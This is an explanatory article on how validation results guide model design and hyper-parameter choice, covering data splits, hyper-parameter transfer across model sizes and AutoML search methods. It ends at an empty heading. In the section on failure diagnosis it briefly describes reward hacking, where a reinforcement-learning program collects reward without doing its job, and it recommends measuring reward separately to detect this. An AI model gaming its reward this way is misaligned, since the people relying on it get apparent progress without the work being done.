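# Why test results feed back into model design and hyper-parameter choice, and what automated machine learning does in that loop

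## What do parameters, hyper-parameters and the three data sets each do?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a label. Developers seldom keep the first model they build. They train one, score it on examples not used in training, change the design or settings based on the score, and train again. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that carries out part of this loop by search. Understanding the loop requires distinguishing the numbers learned during training from the choices a person or program makes beforehand, and knowing which data each step may use.

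### Parameters, hyper-parameters and model definition

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes one of the earliest learning machines, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It used 400 photosensors to read an image of 20 by 20 pixels and sorted the image into one of two classes. It multiplied each pixel value by a coefficient and added up the products. If the sum was positive, the image was assigned to class 1, and otherwise to class -1. The machine set the coefficients itself, by correcting them slightly whenever it misclassified an image.

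Those coefficients are parameters: numbers inside the model that the training algorithm sets from the training data. A small modern network for the same task has more of them. Suppose the 400 pixel values feed a middle layer of 10 units, and the 10 units feed a single output. Each middle unit has one weight for every pixel and one added constant, which makes 4,010 numbers, and the output has 10 weights and a constant of its own. The network therefore has 4,021 parameters. Training starts them at random values and changes them in many small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a handful of training images and computes a loss, L(θ), which measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct labels (θ stands for all 4,021 parameters together). It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

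θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and η, the learning rate, sets how large a step to take. The rule changes θ at every step but not η, which someone has to pick before training begins. This makes η a hyper-parameter, a setting chosen outside the training algorithm. The number of images per step (the batch size) and the total number of steps are also hyper-parameters. Many developers also add a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises L(θ) + λ‖θ‖² instead of L(θ), where the penalty strength λ is another hyper-parameter.

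The model definition is the kind of model and its structure. In the example, the model is a neural network with one middle layer of 10 units. The definition determines how many parameters there are to train. With 20 units instead of 10, the network would have 8,041 parameters.

Texts differ on whether a model's structure counts as a hyper-parameter. *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, counts the number of layers and of units per layer as hyper-parameters, and *VERaiPHY* (2026), a text on machine learning in physics, lists network depth beside learning rate and batch size. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, treat the structure as part of choosing the model and use "hyper-parameter" only for the settings of the training algorithm. The difference matters little because the developer fixes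 both the structure and the training settings before training starts, and "configuration" means one complete choice of both.

Models usually have far more parameters than hyper-parameters. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight simple networks with between about 1,300 and 200,000 parameters. They tuned four hyper-parameters for each network: the learning rate, how fast it shrinks during training, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and the random seed that determines the starting weights.

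Ashmore and colleagues found no consensus on how to choose hyper-parameter values. Some developers keep the defaults of their software framework, some follow the literature or their own experience, and some use trial and error. Others treat tuning as a learning task and use a program to do it. The values matter enough that companies often keep those of their commercial models secret.

### The training, validation and test sets

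A developer with 10,000 labelled images trains on only some of them and keeps the rest for validation and testing. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb of 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, or 7,000, 1,000 and 2,000 images. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) suggests 60/20/20 or 70/15/15 as a starting point, and adds that very large collections can use smaller shares for validation and testing, since even a small share holds plenty of examples.

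The training set fits the parameters. All 4,021 weights and constants of the example network come from those 7,000 images and from nothing else.

The developer uses the validation set to compare configurations. They train several networks on the same 7,000 images, for example one with 10 middle units and another with 20, then score each on the 1,000 validation images and keep the best one. The training algorithm never fits weights to the validation images, but they still affect the final model because the developer uses these scores to choose it. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) also mentions using the validation set to decide when to stop training.

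The developer uses the test set to judge the final model, and it should not guide any choices. *Mathematics of Data Science* says developers should settle every hyper-parameter before using the test set, and then use it exactly once. Lecture notes from UMass Amherst recommend keeping it in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The same caution applies to preparing the data. If the developer subtracts the average brightness from every image, they should compute that average from the 7,000 training images alone and subtract the same value from the other 3,000.

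"Held-out data" is the common name for everything that does not fit the parameters, so it covers the validation set and the test set alike. Both exist to estimate the same quantity, the generalisation error, which is the error the model would make on average on new data from the same source. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* defines it as the expected loss on a random future example. In symbols, for a model f, an input x with correct label y, and a loss ℓ:

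generalisation error = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The left side is the average loss over every example the source could produce, a set nobody has in full. The right side estimates it by averaging over the developer's n held-out examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the sum counts mistakes, so a network that mislabels 140 of the 2,000 test images has an estimated generalisation error of 7%.

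The holdout method sets aside one fixed portion of the data in this way. It takes little computation because each configuration is trained only once, but the network cannot learn from the images in the validation set. A very small validation set leaves more images for training but gives a poorer estimate of performance. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech suggest avoiding this trade-off by retraining on the whole data set after the validation set has been used to choose a configuration.

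In k-fold cross-validation, which Ashmore and colleagues describe, the developer cuts the data into k equal parts that do not overlap, trains on all but one of them and validates on the part left out. The developer repeats this k times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the k errors. In the example, the 2,000 test images remain set aside and the other 8,000 form, say, five parts of 1,600. Each of these 8,000 images is used once for validation and four times for training. This takes more computing time, because comparing 20 configurations requires 100 rounds of training instead of 20.

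### When "test" means validation

In everyday use, people mix up the names of the three data sets. A developer who reports having "tested" twelve versions of a network has usually compared them on a validation set. *Learning Phases*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that authors use "training", "testing" and "validation" inconsistently, and published work confirms this.

Some of the confusion arises because, as Fregonara and colleagues point out, benchmark organisers often withhold the official test labels. Researchers therefore report results on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the development (validation) split of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They have often used the same data to choose the model. The published code of three image-recognition models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation split "test" in its printed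 output.

*Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022) reverses the textbook uses of "test" and "validate". In its process, developers test repeatedly while they are still adjusting the model and validate once at the end. This is closer to usage in software engineering, where validation is an independent check that a finished system meets its users' needs. Ashmore and colleagues avoid the clash by calling the final set the verification data set.

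The EU's AI Act defines the three data sets the same way textbooks do. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and validation data are used to tune its "non-learnable parameters", which are the hyper-parameters. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

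A data set's role depends on its use, not its name. According to Georgia Tech's notes, a test set becomes a validation set once its result affects the choice of model. It can then no longer give an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance, because the model was chosen partly for doing well on those particular examples.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the developer of the image classifier needs an error of at most 5%. The first configuration has 10 middle units, a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights. Training sets the 4,021 parameters. The developer then runs the network on the 1,000 validation images, and it mislabels 120 of them.

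That result is the verdict, a score or a pass or fail that determines the next step. Here the network fails, with an error of 12% against a target of 5%. The error on the training images is only 2%, so the developer suspects that the network has fitted the peculiarities of those images too closely. A penalty on large weights might help, so the developer sets λ to 0.001, leaves everything else unchanged and trains again from fresh random weights. This time the network mislabels 80 validation images. Next, the developer might change the model definition to use 20 units instead of 10. The new network has 8,041 parameters, so the old weights are of no direct use and training has to start over. When a configuration brings the validation error below 5%, the developer scores the chosen network once on the test set.

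Ritz and colleagues, at LMU Munich and Siemens, describe the same sequence as a formal process. It begins with a specification in ordinary language, which the developers translate into a performance indicator. If the model must recognise certain objects in images with a probability above 0.99, a suitable indicator is recall, the share of those objects that the model finds. The developers then define the model, choose the hyper-parameters (which here include the choice of loss), train the model and test it against the indicator. Training lowers the loss, but the indicator may not improve as the loss falls. The developers use the test result to revise earlier steps, mainly the model definition and the hyper-parameters. AutoML software does this part of the work by proposing the next configuration in the developer's place.

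The guidance for developers at Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, is similar. According to *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a developer selects the data and a metric, writes tests for each stage of the work, lists candidate models, from decision trees to large neural networks, and tunes the hyper-parameters. When a model looks ready, the developer tags it "request_review", which alerts the administrators who advise on putting it into production.

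### Where the cycle sits in the life of a model

Ashmore and colleagues surveyed how developers can show that a learned component is safe enough for uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. They divide the component's lifecycle into four stages.

In the first stage, data management, developers collect examples, clean and label them, add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to gather, and check the result for gaps. This stage produces the training and validation data, and a separate verification set that an independent team can use.

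In model learning, the development team selects the type of model, constructs the loss function, chooses the hyper-parameters and trains the model. Most iterations of the cycle happen in this stage, as the team fits the parameters, checks them on the validation set, changes the hyper-parameters and repeats. If no configuration performs well enough, the team returns to data management with a report of where the model falls short.

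A model that performs well enough moves on to verification, which can be test-based or formal. Test-based verification estimates the generalisation error on the verification set and compares it with criteria derived from the requirements. That set may include cases chosen to probe a particular weakness. Formal verification proves mathematically that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Tetzlaff (2022), in *BPMN4sML*, a thesis that builds on this life cycle, adds that the evidence may include a comparison with a model already in service, which the new one should beat. If the model fails verification, the team returns to model learning or data management, and the verification data then influence the next model.

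Deployment, the last stage, puts the verified model into a working system, where engineers monitor and update it. The inputs the system receives in operation can go back to data management as new examples for training a replacement model.

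## Why can the model and its hyper-parameters not be settled before testing?

The developer of the image classifier chose a penalty strength only after seeing the first network's validation error, because they had no sound way to choose it earlier. A good configuration is one whose trained model makes few errors on new data, and nobody can measure that error before the model is trained. Error on the training data can't guide this choice, because it is always lowest with no penalty and tends to fall as the model grows. Researchers can predict some hyper-parameters without trying them on the model itself, but most of their predictions rest on tests of other, usually smaller, models.

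### Two nested problems

Choosing a model involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is training. For a fixed configuration c, the training algorithm looks for the parameters θ with the lowest training loss, plus any penalty that c includes:

θ̂(c) = argmin over θ of L_train(θ; c)

Here "argmin" means the value at which the expression is smallest. The outer problem is the choice of configuration. The developer wants the c whose trained model has the lowest generalisation error, and uses the validation loss to estimate that error:

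c* = argmin over c of L_val(θ̂(c))

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the best learning rate for a language model as the one that gives the lowest validation loss for a given number of parameters, amount of training data and set of other hyper-parameters.

Gradient steps handle the inner problem, but the outer problem is harder. No formula gives θ̂(c) for a neural network, so the only general way to find a configuration's validation loss is to train a model with it and evaluate that model on the validation set.

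### Why training loss cannot make the outer choice

A very small case of ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on its slope, shows the difficulty. Suppose the model is y = wx, with the slope w as its only parameter, and the training data are the points (1, 3) and (2, 3). Training minimises

(3 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw²

and setting the derivative to zero gives w = 9/(5 + λ). The developer tries three penalties and checks each line on a held-out point, (3, 4).

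| Penalty λ | Slope w | Training error | Squared error on (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5 | 1 |

A developer who went by training error would choose no penalty, which gives the worst prediction of the three on the held-out point. The developer would make the same choice with any training data, because training with λ = 0 minimises the training error itself, and no other penalty can produce a lower one. The training objective rises with λ at a rate of w², so gradient descent would push λ down to zero if λ were trained as another parameter.

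Richer models have the same advantage. A network with 20 middle units can compute the same outputs as any network with 10 if its extra units have zero weight in the output. Its lowest possible training loss is therefore never higher than the smaller network's, even if it does worse on new images.

This argument applies only to loss on examples that have already shaped the parameters. In pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model, the model usually trains on each passage about once, so the loss at each step comes from text it has not yet learned from. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared smoothed training loss with validation loss across many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and found that both were lowest at the same combination. In that setting the training loss works much like a held-out test, though the developer still has to train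 the models to obtain it.

### Why reasoning in advance falls short

Even an expert cannot work out the best penalty from the training data alone. In the ridge example, the best penalty for the held-out point (3, 4) is 1.75. If that point had been (3, 6), the best penalty would have been 0, even though the two training points are the same in both cases. The best penalty depends on how new data differ from the training data, which the developer does not know.

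Hyper-parameters also interact, so it is unsafe to settle them one at a time. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, gave different parts of a language model their own learning rates. The learning rate at which training broke down differed between parts, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and depended on the rates of the other parts. They also compared 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate during training. The best schedule for a short run was never the start of the best schedule for a longer one, so a developer who extends training may need to change the schedule from early on.

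Training is also random. The starting weights and the order of the examples usually vary between runs, so two runs of the same configuration can produce models with different errors. This is why Fregonara and colleagues could tune the random seed like an ordinary hyper-parameter. Ritz and colleagues, citing reviews of software engineering for machine learning, report that even slight changes in the set-up can have drastic effects.

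Theory helps with some choices, but it has often arrived late. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe how this happened with normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network. In 2017, the designers of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, placed these layers after each block. In 2018, other researchers moved them in front of each block to make training more stable. A 2019 study found that the new position worked better in most settings, but the old one worked better for machine translation with plentiful data. A theoretical analysis largely settled the matter in 2020, after developers had been training both versions for about two years.

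### What each kind of failure suggests changing

A test result is most useful when it includes some detail about the failure. Ashmore and colleagues note that hyper-parameters control overfitting, underfitting and model complexity, but some failures call for other changes. The table lists the usual first responses.

| What the test shows | Likely cause | Usual change |
|---|---|---|
| High error on both training and validation data | Underfitting: the model is too simple or training was too short | More units or layers, a weaker penalty, longer training |
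| Low training error, much higher validation error | Overfitting | A stronger penalty, a smaller model, more training examples |
| Good average, poor results on one group of inputs | Few examples of that group, or a loss that gives it little weight | More examples of the group, or a heavier loss for mistakes on it |
| Good results on clean inputs, poor results on slightly altered ones | The output depends on details that the alteration destroys | Training on altered copies, or a model definition less sensitive to small changes |
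| Falling loss, no gain on the performance indicator | The loss does not match the requirement | A different loss |

The image classifier's first network overfit its training data. If its training error had been 11% instead of 2%, a penalty would probably have made the network perform worse.

A low average error can also hide a high error on one kind of image. Suppose a later network mislabels 40 of the 1,000 validation images, a 4% error that meets the 5% target. If 50 of the 1,000 images show night scenes and the network mislabels 25 of them, its error at night is 50%. When the training set contains few night scenes, changing the learning rate is unlikely to fix this, and the team needs to go back and collect more of them.

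Faulty labels are another problem that tuning cannot solve. If 60 of the 1,000 validation labels are wrong, a network that recognises every image correctly will still have a measured error of 6% and miss the target. One warning sign is that very different configurations all fail on the same examples. The developer should then check those examples before training anything else.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a simulated environment replaces the data set. Ritz and colleagues describe tasks for several cooperating programs that may be too hard at first for the programs to learn anything. The developer can change the simulation to start with a few programs and add more later. They also recommend measuring the reward separately from the real target. If the reward rises without progress on the target, the program may have found a way to collect reward without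 doing the job, known as reward hacking.

These diagnoses narrow the options but do not determine exact values. Overfitting, for example, suggests a stronger penalty, but the developer has to train and test again to find out whether λ should be 0.001 or 0.01.

### How conventional software differs

Machine learning and conventional software development both start from requirements. In an example from Ashmore and colleagues, the requirements for a classifier of British road signs follow from those for a self-driving car meant for the UK. In conventional software, engineers keep deriving more specific requirements in this way until they have a design, and programmers write the rules that implement it. If a test fails, they can usually trace the failure to a particular rule and correct it.

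A neural network learns what a stop sign looks like from data, not from a written rule. Ashmore and colleagues observe that the data encode the requirement, and developers find out by experiment whether a configuration can extract it. Ritz and colleagues add that engineers can inspect every parameter of a trained model and still be unable to explain an output. A repair can also affect more than the fault it targets, since retraining can change every weight and hence the model's behaviour on inputs it previously handled correctly.

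Conventional programming also relies on testing, but to a lesser degree than machine learning. Programmers find faults by testing and choose settings such as memory sizes by measurement. Some of machine learning is also already routine. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2024) point out in *AutonoML* that standard software can fit a chosen model with little effort, while a data scientist typically still picks the model, the evaluation metric and the validation strategy.

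### Choosing settings with fewer held-out tests

One older method selects the penalty from the training data alone. It treats the penalty as a prior belief about the parameters, so that a strong penalty means weights are probably close to zero. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training labels y, averaged over all parameter values according to how plausible the penalty makes them:

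p(y | λ) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | λ) dθ

A very weak penalty spreads the belief over a wide range of slopes, most of which fit the data badly, so the average likelihood is low. A very strong one leaves little weight on the slopes that fit well. In the ridge example, suppose the labels contain random noise with a variance of 1. Taking minus twice the logarithm of the marginal likelihood and dropping constants gives a score where lower is better. The score is 6.3 for a penalty of 1, 9.8 for a penalty of 4, and infinity for no penalty. The method therefore picks 1, as the held-out point did, without using that point. But this choice depends on the assumed noise variance being right, since the method would pick 4 if the variance were assumed to be 9.

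According to *σTransfer* (2026), David MacKay developed this approach for neural networks in 1992. The integral has no exact solution for a network with thousands of weights, so he approximated it with a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. This still requires training the network first.

Another method still needs held-out validation data, but gets more information from each trial by calculating how the validation loss changes with a hyper-parameter. In the ridge example this loss is (3w − 4)², with w = 9/(5 + λ). At λ = 1 its derivative with respect to λ is −0.75, so a slightly stronger penalty would reduce the loss. For a neural network, the software has to calculate how λ affects the final weights, for instance by tracing its influence back through the training steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite methods of this kind from 2015 and 2020. These methods suit settings that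 vary smoothly, such as a penalty, but do not apply directly to the number of layers.

### Predicting settings from smaller models

Developers cannot run a full hyper-parameter search on the largest language models, where one poor choice of learning rate can waste millions of dollars of computing time. Instead, they search on small models and use the results to choose hyper-parameters for the large one. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. One is to fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the best values found at several small sizes. The other is to rescale the network's settings so that the best values stay roughly the same at every size.

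Li and colleagues fitted a formula they call Step Law. For a model with N parameters and D tokens (pieces of text) of training data, it gives:

best learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307)

best batch size = 0.58 · D^(0.571)

Researchers trained 3,700 models to obtain and check a rule for predicting good hyper-parameters, using nearly one million hours of computing on high-end chips. On a test case left out of the fit, the predicted hyper-parameters gave a loss within about 0.09% of the lowest found by exhaustive search.

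The formula works less well outside its original range. Li and colleagues had used models with about 60 million to 1 billion parameters. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) applied it to models with about 250,000 to 2 million. The predicted learning rate was too high by a median factor of four. A formula of the same shape still fitted, but with different constants, which took hundreds more training runs to find.

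Formulas from different laboratories can even predict opposite changes in the best learning rate. Doubling the training data raises it by 24% under Step Law but lowers it by 22% under the formula of Zhou and colleagues. This may be partly because Step Law increases the batch size as the data grow, while Zhou and colleagues kept it fixed. A developer who borrows a formula should therefore check that it came from a training recipe similar to their own.

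The best-known rescaling method is maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up inputs from all n units in the layer below. If every weight changes by a fixed amount in one training step, the sum can change in proportion to n, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network may be far too large for a wide one. With the commonly used Adam family of training algorithms, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width increases, and adjusts the starting weights and some other settings. Developers can then reuse a learning rate tuned on a narrow network in a wide one. *σTransfer* describes the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a model of 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one of 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as one pretraining run of the larger model.

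Mathematical support for learning rate transfer under μP covers only simple cases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) deals with linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps that practical networks need, and with training that uses the whole data set at every step, as *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes. Kalra and Barkeshli found that several assumptions behind μP do not hold in practice. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that μP makes to a standard language model and found that nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) instead emphasizes weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights during training, and reports that transfer was poor on longer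 runs with the usual form of weight decay.

Tuned settings also do not always transfer. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) warns that architecture, batch size and training duration may not carry over under μP. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a 12-layer image model worked well on wider models of similar depth, but a much deeper model underfitted. The learning rate also needs to be corrected for training length, and researchers disagree about how much. For a run eight times as long, the cube-root rule in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) halves the learning rate, while the square-root pattern that Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed at a fixed batch size divides it by about 2.8.

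### How far transfer removes the need for trials

Recent large-scale results are encouraging but mixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple extended μP to cover depth, batch size and training length. They tuned separate settings for each part of a 50-million-parameter model, then used them without further tuning in a run with about 600 times as much compute. The larger model reached a given loss 1.32 times as fast as one that used the same tuned values in every part. The advantage shrank slowly as models grew, and the team tested only one data set and one type of learning-rate schedule.

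Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, combined both approaches at the Korean company Kakao. They trained a 10.8-billion-parameter model at five learning rates on about 500 billion tokens, fitted a line to how the best rate changed during training, and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. They then used μP to apply the predicted rate to a 155-billion-parameter model with the same number of layers. The full training run took about 98 times as much computation as the five small runs combined.

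Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 4-billion-parameter model with each and testing both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model trained with the fitted formula's learning rate answered 43.51% of the questions correctly, against 42.23% for the one trained with transferred settings. The formula also did better on a 12-billion-parameter model. So a model can train successfully with transferred settings and still perform worse than it could have.

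Even small models need a great deal of testing. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict the loss of larger language models from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no pattern with 4 configurations at each size, and needed 256 per size for an accurate prediction. The share of random configurations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million, so a developer would need, on average, about 13 random tries to find one at the smaller size and fewer than 4 at the larger. This makes it sensible to do most of the searching on small models, especially as one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

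Their method also reproduced the preference for placing normalisation layers before each block, using at least 128 configurations per size for each design. But when they extended the two curves well beyond the sizes tested, which design came out better depended on an assumption about the lowest loss each could reach. Choices about data are even less predictable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models with standard learning rates ranked mixtures of training data only roughly as large models did, with a rank correlation below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. Lowering the small models' learning rates improved the agreement.

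*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that experiments on small models cannot show by themselves that their results hold at larger sizes, so researchers have to confirm the results with larger runs. For the very largest models, that check is only partial. Kim and colleagues saw stable training and competitive benchmark scores at the learning rate they had predicted, but testing whether another rate was better at full size would have cost too much.

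## What does automated machine learning automate, and how does it search?

Even on small models, a reliable search can take hundreds of training runs, and a person choosing each configuration by hand would spend most of their time waiting for results. AutoML automates the step between getting a test result and choosing the next configuration. People still decide what the model is for, which data it learns from, how to score it and which configurations the software may try.

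### What the software does and what people decide

*DREAM* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that most AutoML tools for neural networks follow. After preparing the data, the tool runs a series of trials. In each trial it generates a configuration, trains the model and measures its validation accuracy. The search stops when a model reaches the accuracy the user asked for or when the tool reaches its trial limit.

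The search space is the set of configurations the tool may try, and the search strategy is the rule for choosing the next one to try. For the image classifier, the developer might allow 5 to 50 middle units, learning rates from 0.001 to 1 and penalties from 0 to 0.1. The tool could then run 100 trials overnight.

The search can use a different measure from training. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the inner loss, which training minimises, from the outer loss, which the search uses to compare trained models. Gradient descent needs an inner loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but the search needs only one number per trained model, so the developer can choose the error rate or whichever metric best fits the requirement.

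According to *Automating Data Science* (De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues, 2022), automation has gone furthest in model building because the task has a precise goal and depends little on the subject of the data. Data preparation often takes 80% of the human effort in a project and is harder to automate. In one example from the paper, researchers studying shrub growth in the tundra had to merge plant measurements with temperature records, reconcile different spellings of plant names, and remove observations more than eight standard deviations from the mean. Researchers can't use a validation score to choose such a cut-off, because changing the cut-off also changes the data that produce the score.

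Splitting the data also takes judgement. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes two people with the same card transaction records. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, so she can hold out a random sample. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. With a random split, he would overestimate how well his model will work. The table of transactions looks the same in both cases, so software can't infer the right split from it. AutoGluon, a widely used open-source AutoML system, leaves this decision to the user. According to its *Version 1.6.0* notes, users can declare that their data are grouped or ordered in time, and every internal validation split then respects that structure.

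### The outer cycle

A person still reads the result of a search and decides whether to run another one. Suppose the classifier's search ends with 50 middle units, the largest number allowed, and a validation error of 6%. A larger network might do better, so the developer could raise the limit to 200 and search again. If most of the mistakes were on night scenes, the developer would collect more night images instead.

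Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* suggests that people sort the hyper-parameters into three groups before each round. Scientific hyper-parameters are those whose effect they want to measure, nuisance ones need tuning to make the comparison fair, and fixed ones stay the same throughout the round. A developer comparing 10 units with 20 would treat the number of units as scientific and the learning rate as a nuisance, since each network may need its own learning rate. The guide recommends automatic Bayesian optimisation mainly for the final tuning, after people have learned which ranges are worth searching.

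A search space that leaves out useful options can limit any search strategy. Zhang and colleagues examined AutoKeras, a popular tool that always used the same activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit) and the same method for setting the starting weights. They added alternatives for both, more training options, and a new search strategy that used details of each training run as well as its final score. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they set a target of 75% validation accuracy. AutoKeras reached it in 9.5 hours with its best search strategy, but its other two reached only 71.2% after 24 hours and 70.8% after three days. The modified system reached the target in 95 minutes. The team changed both the search space and the strategy, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

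Language models can now help widen the search space. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), researchers added models written by AI agents to AutoGluon, which used them in its final combination of models on 43 of 45 data sets.

### Choosing the algorithm and its settings together

According to *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020), early systems chose a learning algorithm for a data set assuming that every algorithm would run with its default settings. This assumption can lead a system to choose the wrong algorithm. For example, a decision tree might have a 12% error with default settings and a neural network 14%. If tuning lowers the tree's error to 11% and the network's to 7%, a system that compared only the default settings would have rejected the better algorithm.

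Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, therefore merged the two choices into one problem, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyper-parameter optimisation, or CASH. Given a set of algorithms A₁, A₂ and so on, each with its own space of settings H₁, H₂ and so on, the task is to find

(A\*, h\*) = argmin over Aⱼ and h in Hⱼ of (1/k) · Σ L(Aⱼ, h, trainᵢ, validᵢ)

Here L is the error on the i-th validation part after algorithm Aⱼ with settings h has trained on the matching training part. The sum runs over the k parts of a cross-validation, so the solution is the algorithm and settings with the lowest average validation error.

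Thornton and colleagues then treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyper-parameter, which turns CASH into a single search. Most of the other hyper-parameters become conditional, meaning they have an effect only when another hyper-parameter takes certain values. For example, the number of units in a third layer matters only if the algorithm is a neural network with at least three layers. A search method that ignores these conditions can waste trials. If the current algorithm is a decision tree, ten trials that vary only the units in a third layer will train the same tree ten times.

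### Grid search and random search

In grid search, the developer lists a few values for each hyper-parameter, and the software tries every combination. The number of trials is the product of the lengths of the lists, so it grows quickly. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) used a grid with three values for each of three hyper-parameters and five values for a fourth, which made 135 configurations. A fifth hyper-parameter with three values would have raised the number to 405.

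Random search draws a value for every hyper-parameter independently in each trial. With nine trials and two hyper-parameters, a 3-by-3 grid tests only three learning rates and three penalties, while random search tests nine of each. If the learning rate matters a lot and the penalty hardly at all, most of the grid's trials repeat learning rates it has already tested. *ExaTune* (2026) credits James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio with showing that random search does better than a grid when some hyper-parameters matter much more than others.

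If 5% of the search space is good enough, 60 random trials will find at least one good configuration about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This holds however many hyper-parameters there are. The trials can also run at the same time on different machines. But random search does not use the results of earlier trials, so after ten failures near a learning rate of 1, it is as likely to try that value as it was at the start.

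### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results to choose the next trial. It relies on a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the validation error of a configuration nobody has trained yet and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the configurations tried so far and their validation errors.
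2. Use the surrogate to score many untried configurations by how useful it would be to test them.
3. Train the model with the highest-scoring configuration and measure its validation error.
4. Add the result to the record and return to step 1.

A common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar errors. Its predictions become less certain farther from the configurations the search has tried.

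The score in step 2 has to balance two aims. Testing near the best known configuration will probably bring a small gain, while testing in an unexplored region may bring a large gain or none. A widely used score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best error so far, counting every failure to beat it as zero. If the surrogate predicts an error with mean m and standard deviation s, following a bell curve, and the best error so far is e, then

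expected improvement = s · [u · Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (e − m)/s

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, and φ(u) is the height of its bell curve at u.

Suppose the best error so far is 0.20. The surrogate predicts a mean error of 0.19 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.21 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

For A, u = 0.01/0.005 = 2, and the expected improvement is 0.005 · (2 · 0.977 + 0.054) ≈ 0.0100.

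For B, u = −0.01/0.04 = −0.25, and the expected improvement is 0.04 · (−0.25 · 0.401 + 0.387) ≈ 0.0115.

The search tries B first because B could plausibly reach an error of 0.17 or 0.15. A is more likely to beat the current best (98% versus 40%), but almost certainly by only about 0.01.

Gaussian processes handle categorical and conditional hyper-parameters less naturally. SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) instead uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to varied samples of the results. Thornton and colleagues explain that SMAC uses the average of the trees' predictions as the mean and their disagreement as the uncertainty. The trees can also split on whether a hyper-parameter is active, which suits CASH.

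SMAC also saves computing time during cross-validation. It first compares a new configuration with the current best on a single part of the data. If the new one does worse, SMAC drops it without training on the other parts. The version in Auto-WEKA picked every second configuration at random to guard against a misleading surrogate.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

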